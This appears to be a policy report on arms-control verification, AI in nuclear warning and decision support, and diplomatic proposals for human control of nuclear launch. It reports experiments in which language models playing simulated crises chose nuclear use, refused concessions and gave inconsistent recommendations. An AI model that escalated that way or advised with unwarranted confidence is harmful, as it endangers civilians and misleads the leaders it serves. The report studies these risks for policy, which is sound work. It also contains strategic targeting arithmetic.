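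Morić and Korda propose marking each mobile launcher with a code at its base and removing the code before a patrol. Suppose a base has nine launchers and a satellite passes every six hours. On one pass it photographs six codes, so three launchers are out or under cover. On the next pass it again photographs six.

An opponent can use the codes to work out roughly how long each launcher was gone, because only the codes show whether the same three launchers are still away or others have replaced them. If launcher 7 was at the base at 6:00, missing at noon and back at 18:00, it was away for less than 12 hours. At 40 kilometres an hour, it cannot have gone more than 240 kilometres from the base.

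A circle with that radius covers about 180,000 square kilometres, far too large an area to attack, and the launcher has already returned. If it had stayed out for several days, the limit on its distance would reveal even less about its location.

The codes would help verification much more than they would help an attacker. If the treaty database lists nine codes and a satellite detects a tenth, the country has an undeclared launcher. If the same code appears at two distant bases on the same morning, two vehicles are using it. Neither check requires knowing where launchers patrol.

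Even with its code removed, a launcher might still be identifiable. Every picture taken at the base would show a particular vehicle with its correct label, and engineers could use thousands of these pictures to train software to recognise individual launchers by their dents, repairs or equipment. Images with a resolution of 30 centimetres would not show most of these details, but sharper images from government satellites might. Crews could reduce the risk by fitting the same covers to every launcher before a patrol.

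Even if the software could reliably identify individual launchers, it would be of limited use to an attacker, who would want to destroy them all. It would mainly help the attacker link separate sightings of the same launcher into a track and know which launchers it had not yet found. The attacker would still need satellites or drones to make those sightings.

### What years of records could add

An inspection shows what is at a base on one day, but years of records can show habits, such as how many launchers are usually away from base, whether crews avoid bad weather and how long repairs take. Software can search millions of records for these habits and combine the records with other sources, including satellite pictures and intercepted radio signals.

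Suppose the crews at one base have 200 hiding places but prefer 50 of them, which they use on 80% of patrols. An opponent's satellites spot a launcher in hiding 50 times a year. After one year, the opponent has seen a launcher at each favourite place less than once on average, which is too little to distinguish a preference from chance. After ten years, it has seen one about eight times at each favourite place and less than once at each of the others, which is enough to reveal the crews' preference.

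Knowing which hiding places the launchers use most would also be valuable to an attacker. If a country had ten such bases, an attacker would need 2,000 warheads to hit every hiding place, but only 500 to hit the most used ones. Those 500 warheads would have an 80% chance of hitting each hidden launcher. With three launchers hidden at each base, an attacker would expect six of the 30 to survive, so even this much knowledge would not make a first strike safe.

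The sightings in this example come from the opponent's own satellites. Treaty records would make them more useful by showing which launcher was away, for how long and perhaps why. Analysts could then ignore trips to the repair plant and concentrate on patrols. They might still wrongly predict where launchers would go in a war, because crews could behave differently on alert and could reserve some hiding places for wartime.

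A simple remedy is for the defender to choose hiding places by lottery. If crews used all 200 places equally often, ten years of sightings would reveal no favourites, and 50 warheads would have only a 25% chance of hitting each launcher. In practice, bad roads and the need for fuel would make some places more convenient than others. A government could run its own software on its patrol records to check whether crews were favouring certain places again.

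Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how better analysis could make governments share less. Daley's example, from a discussion of agreements on AI, is a US-Chinese deal to declare large training runs. To check the declarations, each country would want records of how the other used its computer chips. Better software could detect more violations in these records, but it could also reveal how fast a laboratory works or which sites do military research. The inspected country would therefore restrict the records. The other country would become more suspicious and ask for more access, which would look even more like spying.

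Daley's point about stored data applies well to nuclear forces. A government that hands over movement records in 2027 has to consider what software its opponent might use to analyze them in 2040. It cannot take the records back, and a cautious government would assume the worst.

The rest of the loop fits nuclear forces less well. Inspectors need detailed logs to tell permitted from forbidden work in a data centre, because both can run on the same chips, but a satellite can count launchers at a base without any logs. AI mainly makes long, detailed series of records more sensitive, and a treaty can leave most of those out. Some facts become no more dangerous as software improves. An opponent that already knows where a base is, for example, will gain nothing more from its location in 2040.

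### The case for sharing more

Supporters of openness reply that secrecy protects less than governments suppose. According to Morić and Korda, satellites can already see silos, bomber bases, submarines in port and mobile launchers at their bases. Private companies sell many of the pictures. A 2026 commentary on commercial satellite images, *Militaries of the World, China Too Can See You Coming*, notes that anyone could watch US forces gather in the Middle East before they attacked Iran. The companies involved included the Chinese firm MizarVision.

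Governments have shared such facts before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before extending them to the more important long-range ones. New START allowed hundreds of inspections, and neither country is known to have lost its ability to retaliate as a result.

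Openness can also make a country safer. Morić and Korda, like Elliott, who helped negotiate New START, expect planners to assume the worst without the treaty's data. If a fairly firm estimate of 1,500 Russian warheads became a range of 1,300 to 1,900, a cautious US planner might prepare for 1,900. Russia would then face a larger US force because it had kept its numbers secret. Drozdenko (2026) adds in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* that information from verification makes each side less likely to mistake routine activity for preparations to attack.

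Vaynman and Volpe recount that in 1967, during negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union. But the officials also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack.

These arguments are convincing for totals, bases and silos. They are much weaker for patrols, because satellites observe launchers in the field only occasionally, and a government would be unwise to give an opponent the missing locations. But a cap can be verified without that information, so the trade-off should be fairly mild for the United States and Russia if they request only the data needed to verify a limit.

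Openness also depends on New START's ban on interfering with satellites, which expired with the treaty, as Drozdenko notes. Restoring the ban would not require either country to disclose anything new.

### Why China keeps its numbers secret

China has stronger reasons for secrecy than Russia or the United States because its force is small enough that even the total number of launchers can help an attacker. Suppose an attacker has found 100 launchers. If China has declared exactly 100, the attacker knows that it has found them all. If the total could be anything from 100 to 130, the attacker has to allow for up to 30 more, and missiles from a few surviving launchers could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

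Silos raise a similar problem. Suppose China had loaded only 30 of its roughly 350 new silos. An opponent that could not tell which ones held missiles would have to aim two warheads at every silo, or about 700 in total. If China revealed which 30 were loaded, the opponent would need only 60. China could safely declare how many silos are loaded only if it kept secret which ones they are.

Secrecy can also hide weakness, as it did for Britain in 1932. A country whose missiles are unreliable or mostly unloaded may deter its opponents better if they don't know this. In 2023 China replaced the leaders of its Rocket Force, which runs its land-based missiles, amid a corruption investigation. Inspectors at the force's bases might learn things that Chinese leaders would want to hide at home as well as abroad.

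Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this reluctance. They expect the trade-off to be most severe in countries where the state controls the press and the military runs the sites that inspectors would visit, because each visit could reveal much else. The United States publishes far more about its forces than China does, so China would probably reveal more new information than it learned from an equal exchange. The Soviet Union resisted inspections for decades partly for this reason.

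Secrecy has drawbacks for China too. US planners who cannot tell how many silos are loaded may assume that most of them are, and advocates of a larger US arsenal can cite all 350 silos. China might accept these drawbacks if it thinks the United States would expand its arsenal anyway, or if it wants US warheads aimed at empty silos.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that China may be waiting until it catches up with the United States. If it catches up with long-range missiles, they expect the technology itself to create few obstacles to verification. With a larger force, China would also have less to fear from publishing its total. Until then, China could more easily accept a limit on launchers, checked by satellite, than a full declaration of which launchers are loaded.

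### Safeguards on shared data

**Delayed reporting** protects the location of mobile forces well. In the earlier example, an attacker would need about 400 warheads to cover everywhere a launcher could have gone in two hours, so a position reported a day late is nearly useless for targeting. Delay would not hide patterns of movement, because an attacker could learn these from old records as easily as from new ones. It would also weaken notices meant to help satellites watch a journey as it happens, such as those for new missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory. A treaty could keep advance notice for factories and use delayed notice for operational bases.

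**Aggregation** means reporting totals instead of individual items. A government might report that a base has nine launchers without saying which ones were there each day. This removes much of the detail that software would need to find patterns in launcher movements, but it also makes double counting harder to detect. Codes that satellites check on a few randomly chosen days a year would be a reasonable compromise.

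**Encrypted declarations** of launcher locations could use the coded hashes that UNIDIR (2025) proposes for empty silos. Each month, the owner would publish a hash of every launcher's location, and the other side would later choose a few locations for the owner to reveal. With 100 launchers and 200 possible hiding places, there are only 20,000 combinations, so a computer could quickly test them all against the hashes. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. But each revealed location would still add to the opponent's record of hiding places, so it would be safer to use the method only for launchers at their bases.

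**Confining inspections to bases** has the best record. Inspectors under the earlier treaties went to declared sites and followed strict rules about what they could see. Woolf stresses that they could not roam in search of banned weapons. Vaynman and Volpe found similar limits in agreements on conventional weapons. The Korean War armistice, for instance, let inspectors count weapons only at certain ports of entry. But such inspections cannot find launchers hidden elsewhere, so the other side has to search for those with its own satellites and spies.

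Limits on how long governments keep the data are the weakest safeguard. Two governments could promise to delete movement records after a year, but neither could prove that it had kept no copy. The promise also wouldn't cover images from their own satellites. Handing the data to a neutral organisation would help only if both sides trusted it to keep spies out, and they have reason to doubt that it could, because the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq.

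It is better not to collect sensitive information in the first place. Daley calls for "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country check what the other side has received. The factory sensor of the 1980s worked on this principle, since it checked each missile for one thing and kept the other details hidden. Satellite images are harder to filter because they show everything in view, though the inspected country can cover what the treaty does not concern.

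Daley also recommends testing how much an opponent could learn from a monitoring system by querying it repeatedly and combining the answers with other data. The United States and Russia could each do this privately before agreeing to share anything. Each would give its own analysts several years of the proposed records and the kind of satellite pictures the other side has, then ask them to predict where its launchers would be the following week. If the analysts did better than chance, the government could remove the records that helped them or change how its crews patrol.

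## Whether AI in warning and decision support makes crises less stable

A country's missiles can survive an attack and still be useless if its leaders cannot get an order through to them. Second-strike capability therefore depends on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) as well as on hidden launchers and submarines. A false warning can also start a war if leaders believe it. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the US requirement as "always/never": a president's order to launch must always get through, and no one may ever launch by accident or without that order. AI could make either half of this requirement easier or harder to meet.

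### Where AI could enter

The US system has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, ground and airborne command posts, phone lines and radios. The military added them piecemeal over decades, and many are old. The table draws on the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February. The last column gives examples of what could go wrong.

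| Part of NC3 | Possible use of AI | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Recognise missile launches in satellite and radar data | Reports an attack that is not happening |
| Intelligence | Combine many reports into one picture | Mistakes an exercise for preparations for war |
| Planning | Draft and check options for the president | Leaves out a more cautious option |
| Communications | Route messages around damaged links | Delays or corrupts an order |
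| Maintenance | Predict which equipment will fail | Misses a fault |
| Launch | Send the order without a person | Starts a nuclear war |

The specialists thought the risk varied widely between uses. They considered AI fairly safe in research, for example, but saw extreme risks in using it to support leaders' decisions.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will keep the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But a president who alone can order a launch may still rely on software for most of what he or she knows about an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI across nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could give leaders false confidence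 in that information.

### Present practice

Governments reveal little about how far they have adopted AI in nuclear warning and decision support. Participants in the February meeting said that AI was already part of some US NC3 components. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, said the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising its nuclear forces, as Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised a "human in the loop" for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions and listed "advanced decision support technology" as a possible improvement to NC3. The two aims are compatible only if the human can tell when the software is wrong.

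Outsiders know more about autonomy in Russia's weapons than about AI in its warning and decision support systems. Horowitz points to the Poseidon underwater drone and to Russian speculation about uncrewed nuclear bombers, an option the United States decided against for its new B-21. China has said little in public about the software in its warning and planning centres.

Horowitz notes that data on real use are lacking, so both sides argue from older accidents, experiments with other kinds of automation, and reasoning about what governments would do.

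### False alarms

In 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko warning system reported an incoming US missile attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. He later explained that a real attack would be unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Oko did not use machine learning, but the case shows that a person can recognize a false alarm by using knowledge the system does not take into account, such as how wars start.

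Machine learning would bring a new difficulty, because it relies on training examples and there are no real examples of a large nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, and it might then make unpredictable errors in situations the simulations left out. An opponent could also try to fool the sensors or corrupt the training data.

Even a very accurate warning system needs a sceptical operator, because most of its alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in calm times the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000, and that the system detects nearly every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

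If AI cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, a large improvement, about ten in 11 alarms would still be false. False alarms would come only about once every 27 years, so few officers would ever have seen the system make a mistake.

In a crisis, officers have more reason to believe an alarm. If the chance of an attack on a given day rose to one in 100, about 91% of the original system's alarms would be real. The remaining 9% would be the most dangerous false alarms, because they would look just like the real ones.

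Warning systems guard against error by using more than one kind of sensor. US satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes, and radars on the ground then track the missile in flight. If each kind gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose one program interprets both sets of data and, in one in 100 false alarms from the satellites, misreads the radar data in the same way. Both would then give a false alarm on the same day about once in 250 years. A government that uses AI for warning would therefore be wise to keep a separate program, or separate people, for each kind of sensor.

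AI could also prevent false alarms. Software does not get tired or angry, and it may recognise a harmless event that would confuse a person. The specialists at the February meeting favoured using AI to find security flaws before an attacker does and to help with maintenance, which could let technicians replace faulty components before they cause an alarm.

### Trusting the machine too much

Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person stops questioning the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In experiments from the 1990s that Horowitz cites, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not point out, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

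In 2003, crews of the US Patriot air defence system trusted it when it misidentified friendly aircraft, and fired on them. A nuclear warning officer would be less able than a Patriot crew to judge a system's reliability, because real attacks are so rare that the officer could never learn from experience how often the system is right.

Training can reduce the problem. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were especially prone to overconfidence, while greater knowledge and experience made them more careful. Officers could also practise in exercises where the software is sometimes wrong, to gain some of the experience they cannot get from real alarms.

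### Speed and attacks on command systems

AI could shorten a crisis even if it isn't part of NC3. If it speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear that they will lose before they can decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or let commanders in the field decide. A speaker at the February meeting argued that delay is useful because it leaves time for diplomacy.

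Horowitz also gives the opposite argument, that detecting a launch sooner with software would give leaders more time to think. Faster detection would add little time for an intercontinental missile, but it would matter more for one fired from a nearby submarine. Software that helped officers check whether an alarm was real might save more time than faster detection.

Leaders may use the extra minutes that AI saves to wait for confirmation, or their staff may fill them with more options and briefings. Which happens depends on the procedures a government adopts.

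Command systems are also targets. Cortino and Murphy warn that cyberattacks using AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, and that a government might mistake such an attack for the start of a larger one or blame the wrong country. The danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share networks. An attacker trying to disrupt an air campaign could cut links that the other side also needs for its nuclear missiles, and the other side would then have to guess whether a nuclear strike was coming.

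The United States is moving its nuclear communications towards digital, internet-like networks, which gives attackers more ways to break in. Large AI models may add to this risk because engineers cannot easily see how they work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that an attacker's changes could spread through such a model unnoticed.

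### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in imaginary nuclear crises. These models could plausibly help staff draft options or summarise intelligence, so their behaviour matters even if they never control a weapon.

In the most detailed of these experiments, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, and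 only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further in 76%. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into the most extreme one.

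GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the story in each scenario, but the difference is a reason not to test a model only in calm conditions.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in four languages. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none and could not retaliate. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. It launched in 93% of runs when the English prompt also told it to reason in English, and in 37% when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five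 of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI, instead had eight models choose from a list of possible responses to 151 scenarios written by specialists. They asked each version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8–22%. The models recommended either using or threatening to use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

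GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a whole crisis against another model | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

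The three percentages measure different things, since a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question gives it one. The rules also explain much of the difference between them. In Payne's game, the side that escalates more gains territory, and a side wins once it has gained enough. Both sides are destroyed only if they choose all-out war on the same turn. Touchent made launching the winning move and told the model that its leaders expected to win. A high rate of nuclear use under these rules may mainly show that the models chose the moves that the rules rewarded.

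### What the games say about NC3

A simulated game is weak evidence about how NC3 would work with AI in it. A real system would use particular software with its own instructions and data, and officers would check its output. None of the three experiments included such officers. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so it is unclear whether people would have made fewer threats. The models tested are also out of date.

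*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from similar experiments that nobody could enforce an arms control agreement if militaries deployed such models. Treaties bind governments, and an opponent can count a government's launchers regardless of what software that government uses for advice.

The experiments are more useful as evidence that models answer inconsistently. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would see one confidently worded recommendation and no sign that the next might differ.

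The same study included questions about arms control. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with agreements in about 70% of their answers, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half. But when the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The models may therefore have refused partly because the original options did not include conditional cooperation, the usual diplomatic answer.

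### When trust and performance differ

Horowitz argues that the danger of AI in nuclear systems depends on how closely people's trust in it matches its performance. He expects the match to change in three stages.

The first is the hype period, when people trust a new technology too much. He considers this stage the most dangerous because militaries that deploy AI during it are most likely to suffer from automation bias. Disappointment and accidents then lead to a "trust gap", when people trust the technology too little. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were already available. A military with too little trust in AI might reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, people's trust comes to match how well the technology performs.

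The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. Militaries will probably judge AI unready and leave it out if it improves slowly, and if it improves quickly, it may become reliable before they depend on it. Horowitz sees the greatest risk at a pace in between, when software is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious faults. He adds that a little too much doubt about AI could be healthy in missile warning, because it would counter automation bias.

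The three stages are a conceptual model, and Horowitz does not test them on nuclear forces. Not every technology follows the pattern, and two rivals could be at different stages. If one trusted its warning software too much and the other trusted its own too little, each might misjudge how quickly the other would act.

### Confidence in retaliation and the pressure to automate

Horowitz also argues that governments confident in their second strike have less reason to take risks with AI. They can wait out an alarm, so they gain little from software that is faster but less reliable. Governments that fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept less reliability in exchange for speed. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples, and thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could reflect its conventional weakness. Authoritarian leaders may also want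 automation because it would reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

According to most accounts, if the Soviet Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A false detection by such a system could cause a catastrophe. But the system could also make leaders more patient, because they would not have to launch early to be sure of retaliation.

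The evidence for Horowitz's argument is thin. He relies mostly on officials' statements and a few Russian projects, and he calls the question an empirical one that the coming years will help to answer. A confident government could also become careless about uses that seem harmless. It might buy software to summarise intelligence and gradually start using it to rank the president's options, a danger that the specialists at the February meeting called "function creep".

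If Horowitz is right, arms limits and governments' use of AI affect each other. In the earlier example of 60 mobile launchers, a government with a 5% chance of losing them all could probably wait for confirmation of an attack. If the chance were 55%, it would have a strong reason to launch on warning and to want software that let it do so faster. Limits on an opponent's interceptors, or on how close its missile submarines may come, could keep that risk down and so reduce the pressure to automate.

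A cap on a country's own launchers could make it more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. Horowitz notes in a footnote that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce the need for such uses. If a treaty limited a worried government to 60 launchers when it wanted 120, the government might turn to faster warning or automatic launch instead. Negotiators would therefore have to consider both whether each side would comply with the cap and what it would do to feel safe under it.

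The end of New START may add to the pressure by removing the ceilings and the shared data. RAND found that the United States and Russia both seem fairly confident of their second strike, so the effect on them is probably small so far. China has a smaller arsenal, so a large US build-up or better US tracking could matter more to its choices about automation.

Restoring New START's ban on interfering with satellites would help protect warning software as well as the people who use it. But the treaty's negotiators were not thinking of machine learning, and its wording would not clearly cover an opponent corrupting the data used to train a warning system. The ban also would not keep humans in control of launch decisions. Governments could promise that directly, though Horowitz expects those least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the least willing to do so.

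## Proposals to put limits on military AI into nuclear talks

The United States, Russia and China have each promised in some form to keep humans in charge of their nuclear weapons. They have never made the promise together, their wording differs, and nobody can check whether they keep it. Some governments and experts want to bring limits on military AI into nuclear negotiations. Others fear that this would burden talks that have not started.

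### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022. In a paper quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, they committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

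Suppose software analyzes satellite data, reports that an attack is under way and recommends a response, which the president approves five minutes later. That would satisfy the Biden-Xi wording, because a human made the decision. It might break the 2022 promise, which also covers the actions that inform the decision. But an officer who glanced at the software's output before passing it on would arguably be "involved", so even the broader wording offers little protection against automation bias.

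The United States has stated its policy on human control of nuclear decisions in both narrow and broad terms. In its defence act for 2025, Congress said that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This wording does not cover the information behind those decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the broader promise, saying the United States would always keep a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing such decisions.

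Two international texts on military AI have wider support. Horowitz reports that 60 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Its first version included the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the final text later that year. The promise reappeared in September 2024 in the closing document of a summit in Seoul. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, 60 countries signed that document, including the United States, Britain and France but not Russia or China.

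### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), drafted by Mexico, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

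The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

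France spoke for the three Western nuclear powers after the committee vote, saying in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and repeating their promise of human control. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records other delegations' reasons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened its draft to win over the nuclear powers, which opposed it anyway.

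The French objection looks weak, since the preamble already recognised that AI could help to verify disarmament. A more likely reason is that the Assembly demanded control over whole NC3 systems, not just the launch decision, and wanted UN bodies to work on the subject. The United States gave a reason like this for opposing a broader resolution on military AI, which the committee approved by 166 votes to five. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had warned of "a global governance regime" for AI. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

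Russia also opposed both resolutions. In December 2024 it had called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it objected to writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" or "explainability" into international agreements, because they have no clear definition in international law. The legal objection is fair, and it also leaves Russia free to decide what human control means.

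| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-country paper, 2022 | Signed | Not a party | Not a party |
| Seoul summit text, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Agreed | Not a party | Agreed |
| UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Latest national statement | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions (2026) | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" (2026) | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" (2025) |

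### The 2026 NPT conference and after

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years, and in 2026 they nearly agreed on a sentence about AI. Sethi and Samudra (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, say that proposals to require human control of NC3 at first had unusually broad support. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed such language in earlier drafts, and that the last draft left it out.

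Dropping AI did not save the conference, which then failed for reasons other than AI. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* also criticised the five recognised nuclear powers for removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations.

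Discussion has continued in weaker forums. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes UN members' first meeting on military AI as a whole, a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI and security with money from all five recognised nuclear powers, according to *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026). In November, US and Russian opposition weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026).

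At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons and warned about AI in NC3. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). The countries most eager to limit AI in NC3 therefore have no NC3 systems of their own. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the main nuclear powers on putting human control into practice.

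### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi have dealt with AI separately from nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The day after their Shenzhen meeting in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further understanding, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

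This goes further than the Biden-Xi statement in one way, because it also covers conventional operations. But Bessent did not define "major", and a cyberattack or a small drone strike might not qualify. He also spoke about launching operations, not about the warnings and advice that lead up to them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Russia was not part of the understanding, although Putin was in Shenzhen that day.

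Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. This is plausible as long as the understanding restricts neither country's technology. A stricter agreement is unlikely. On the day of the summit, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

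### Six proposals

Proposals for adding AI to nuclear diplomacy range from a one-sentence pledge to limits on weapons that AI would guide.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | How a breach might come to light | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge of human control | Launching without a human decision | A leak or a defector | Almost nothing |
| Limits on tasks in NC3 | AI in listed tasks, such as sending a launch order | A leak, or possibly a visit to a command post | Speed, and perhaps better warning |
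| No cyberattacks on NC3 | Breaking into nuclear command systems or corrupting their data | The victim finds the intruder | Intelligence, and a possible way to stop a launch |
| Submarine sanctuaries | Hunting submarines in agreed waters | Sonar, patrols and satellites | The chance to sink missile submarines early in a war |
| Notices and an incidents agreement | Unannounced or dangerous use of some uncrewed systems | An encounter that both sides can see | Some secrecy about those systems |
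| Limits on hardware | Interceptors, satellites or missiles above a set number | Satellites count them | Weapons it wants for other purposes |

### A three-way pledge of human control

In January 2021 an official US commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to match the Western promises, ideally in a statement by all five recognised nuclear powers, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Xi largely matched them six months later, but Russia has not.

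The pledge would address the worst danger, a machine that starts a nuclear war after a false alarm, but it might not cover the systems closest to such a machine. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system left the final launch to local commanders, so Russia could sign the pledge and keep such a system. The pledge might also fail to cover the Poseidon drone, because a person could choose its target and launch it, even though it might then travel for days with no one able to recall it.

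A more useful text would specify which humans decide and when. Russia's 2026 report to the NPT conference refers to strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders, so a pledge that only national leaders may order a launch could build on that language. Such a pledge would also raise the question of who decides if those leaders are dead, which neither Russia nor the United States is likely to answer in public.

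### Keeping AI out of certain tasks

A ban on all AI in NC3 would be unworkable because the United States already uses AI in some components, and the ban would rule out software that predicts faults or exposes a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on its February 2026 meeting of specialists, instead suggests limits for each task. Under its proposal, AI would have no authority to launch, and governments would set narrow roles for AI in decision support. Software bought for maintenance could not be used for riskier tasks without new tests and approval. Horowitz thinks the United States and China might also agree on human involvement in early warning.

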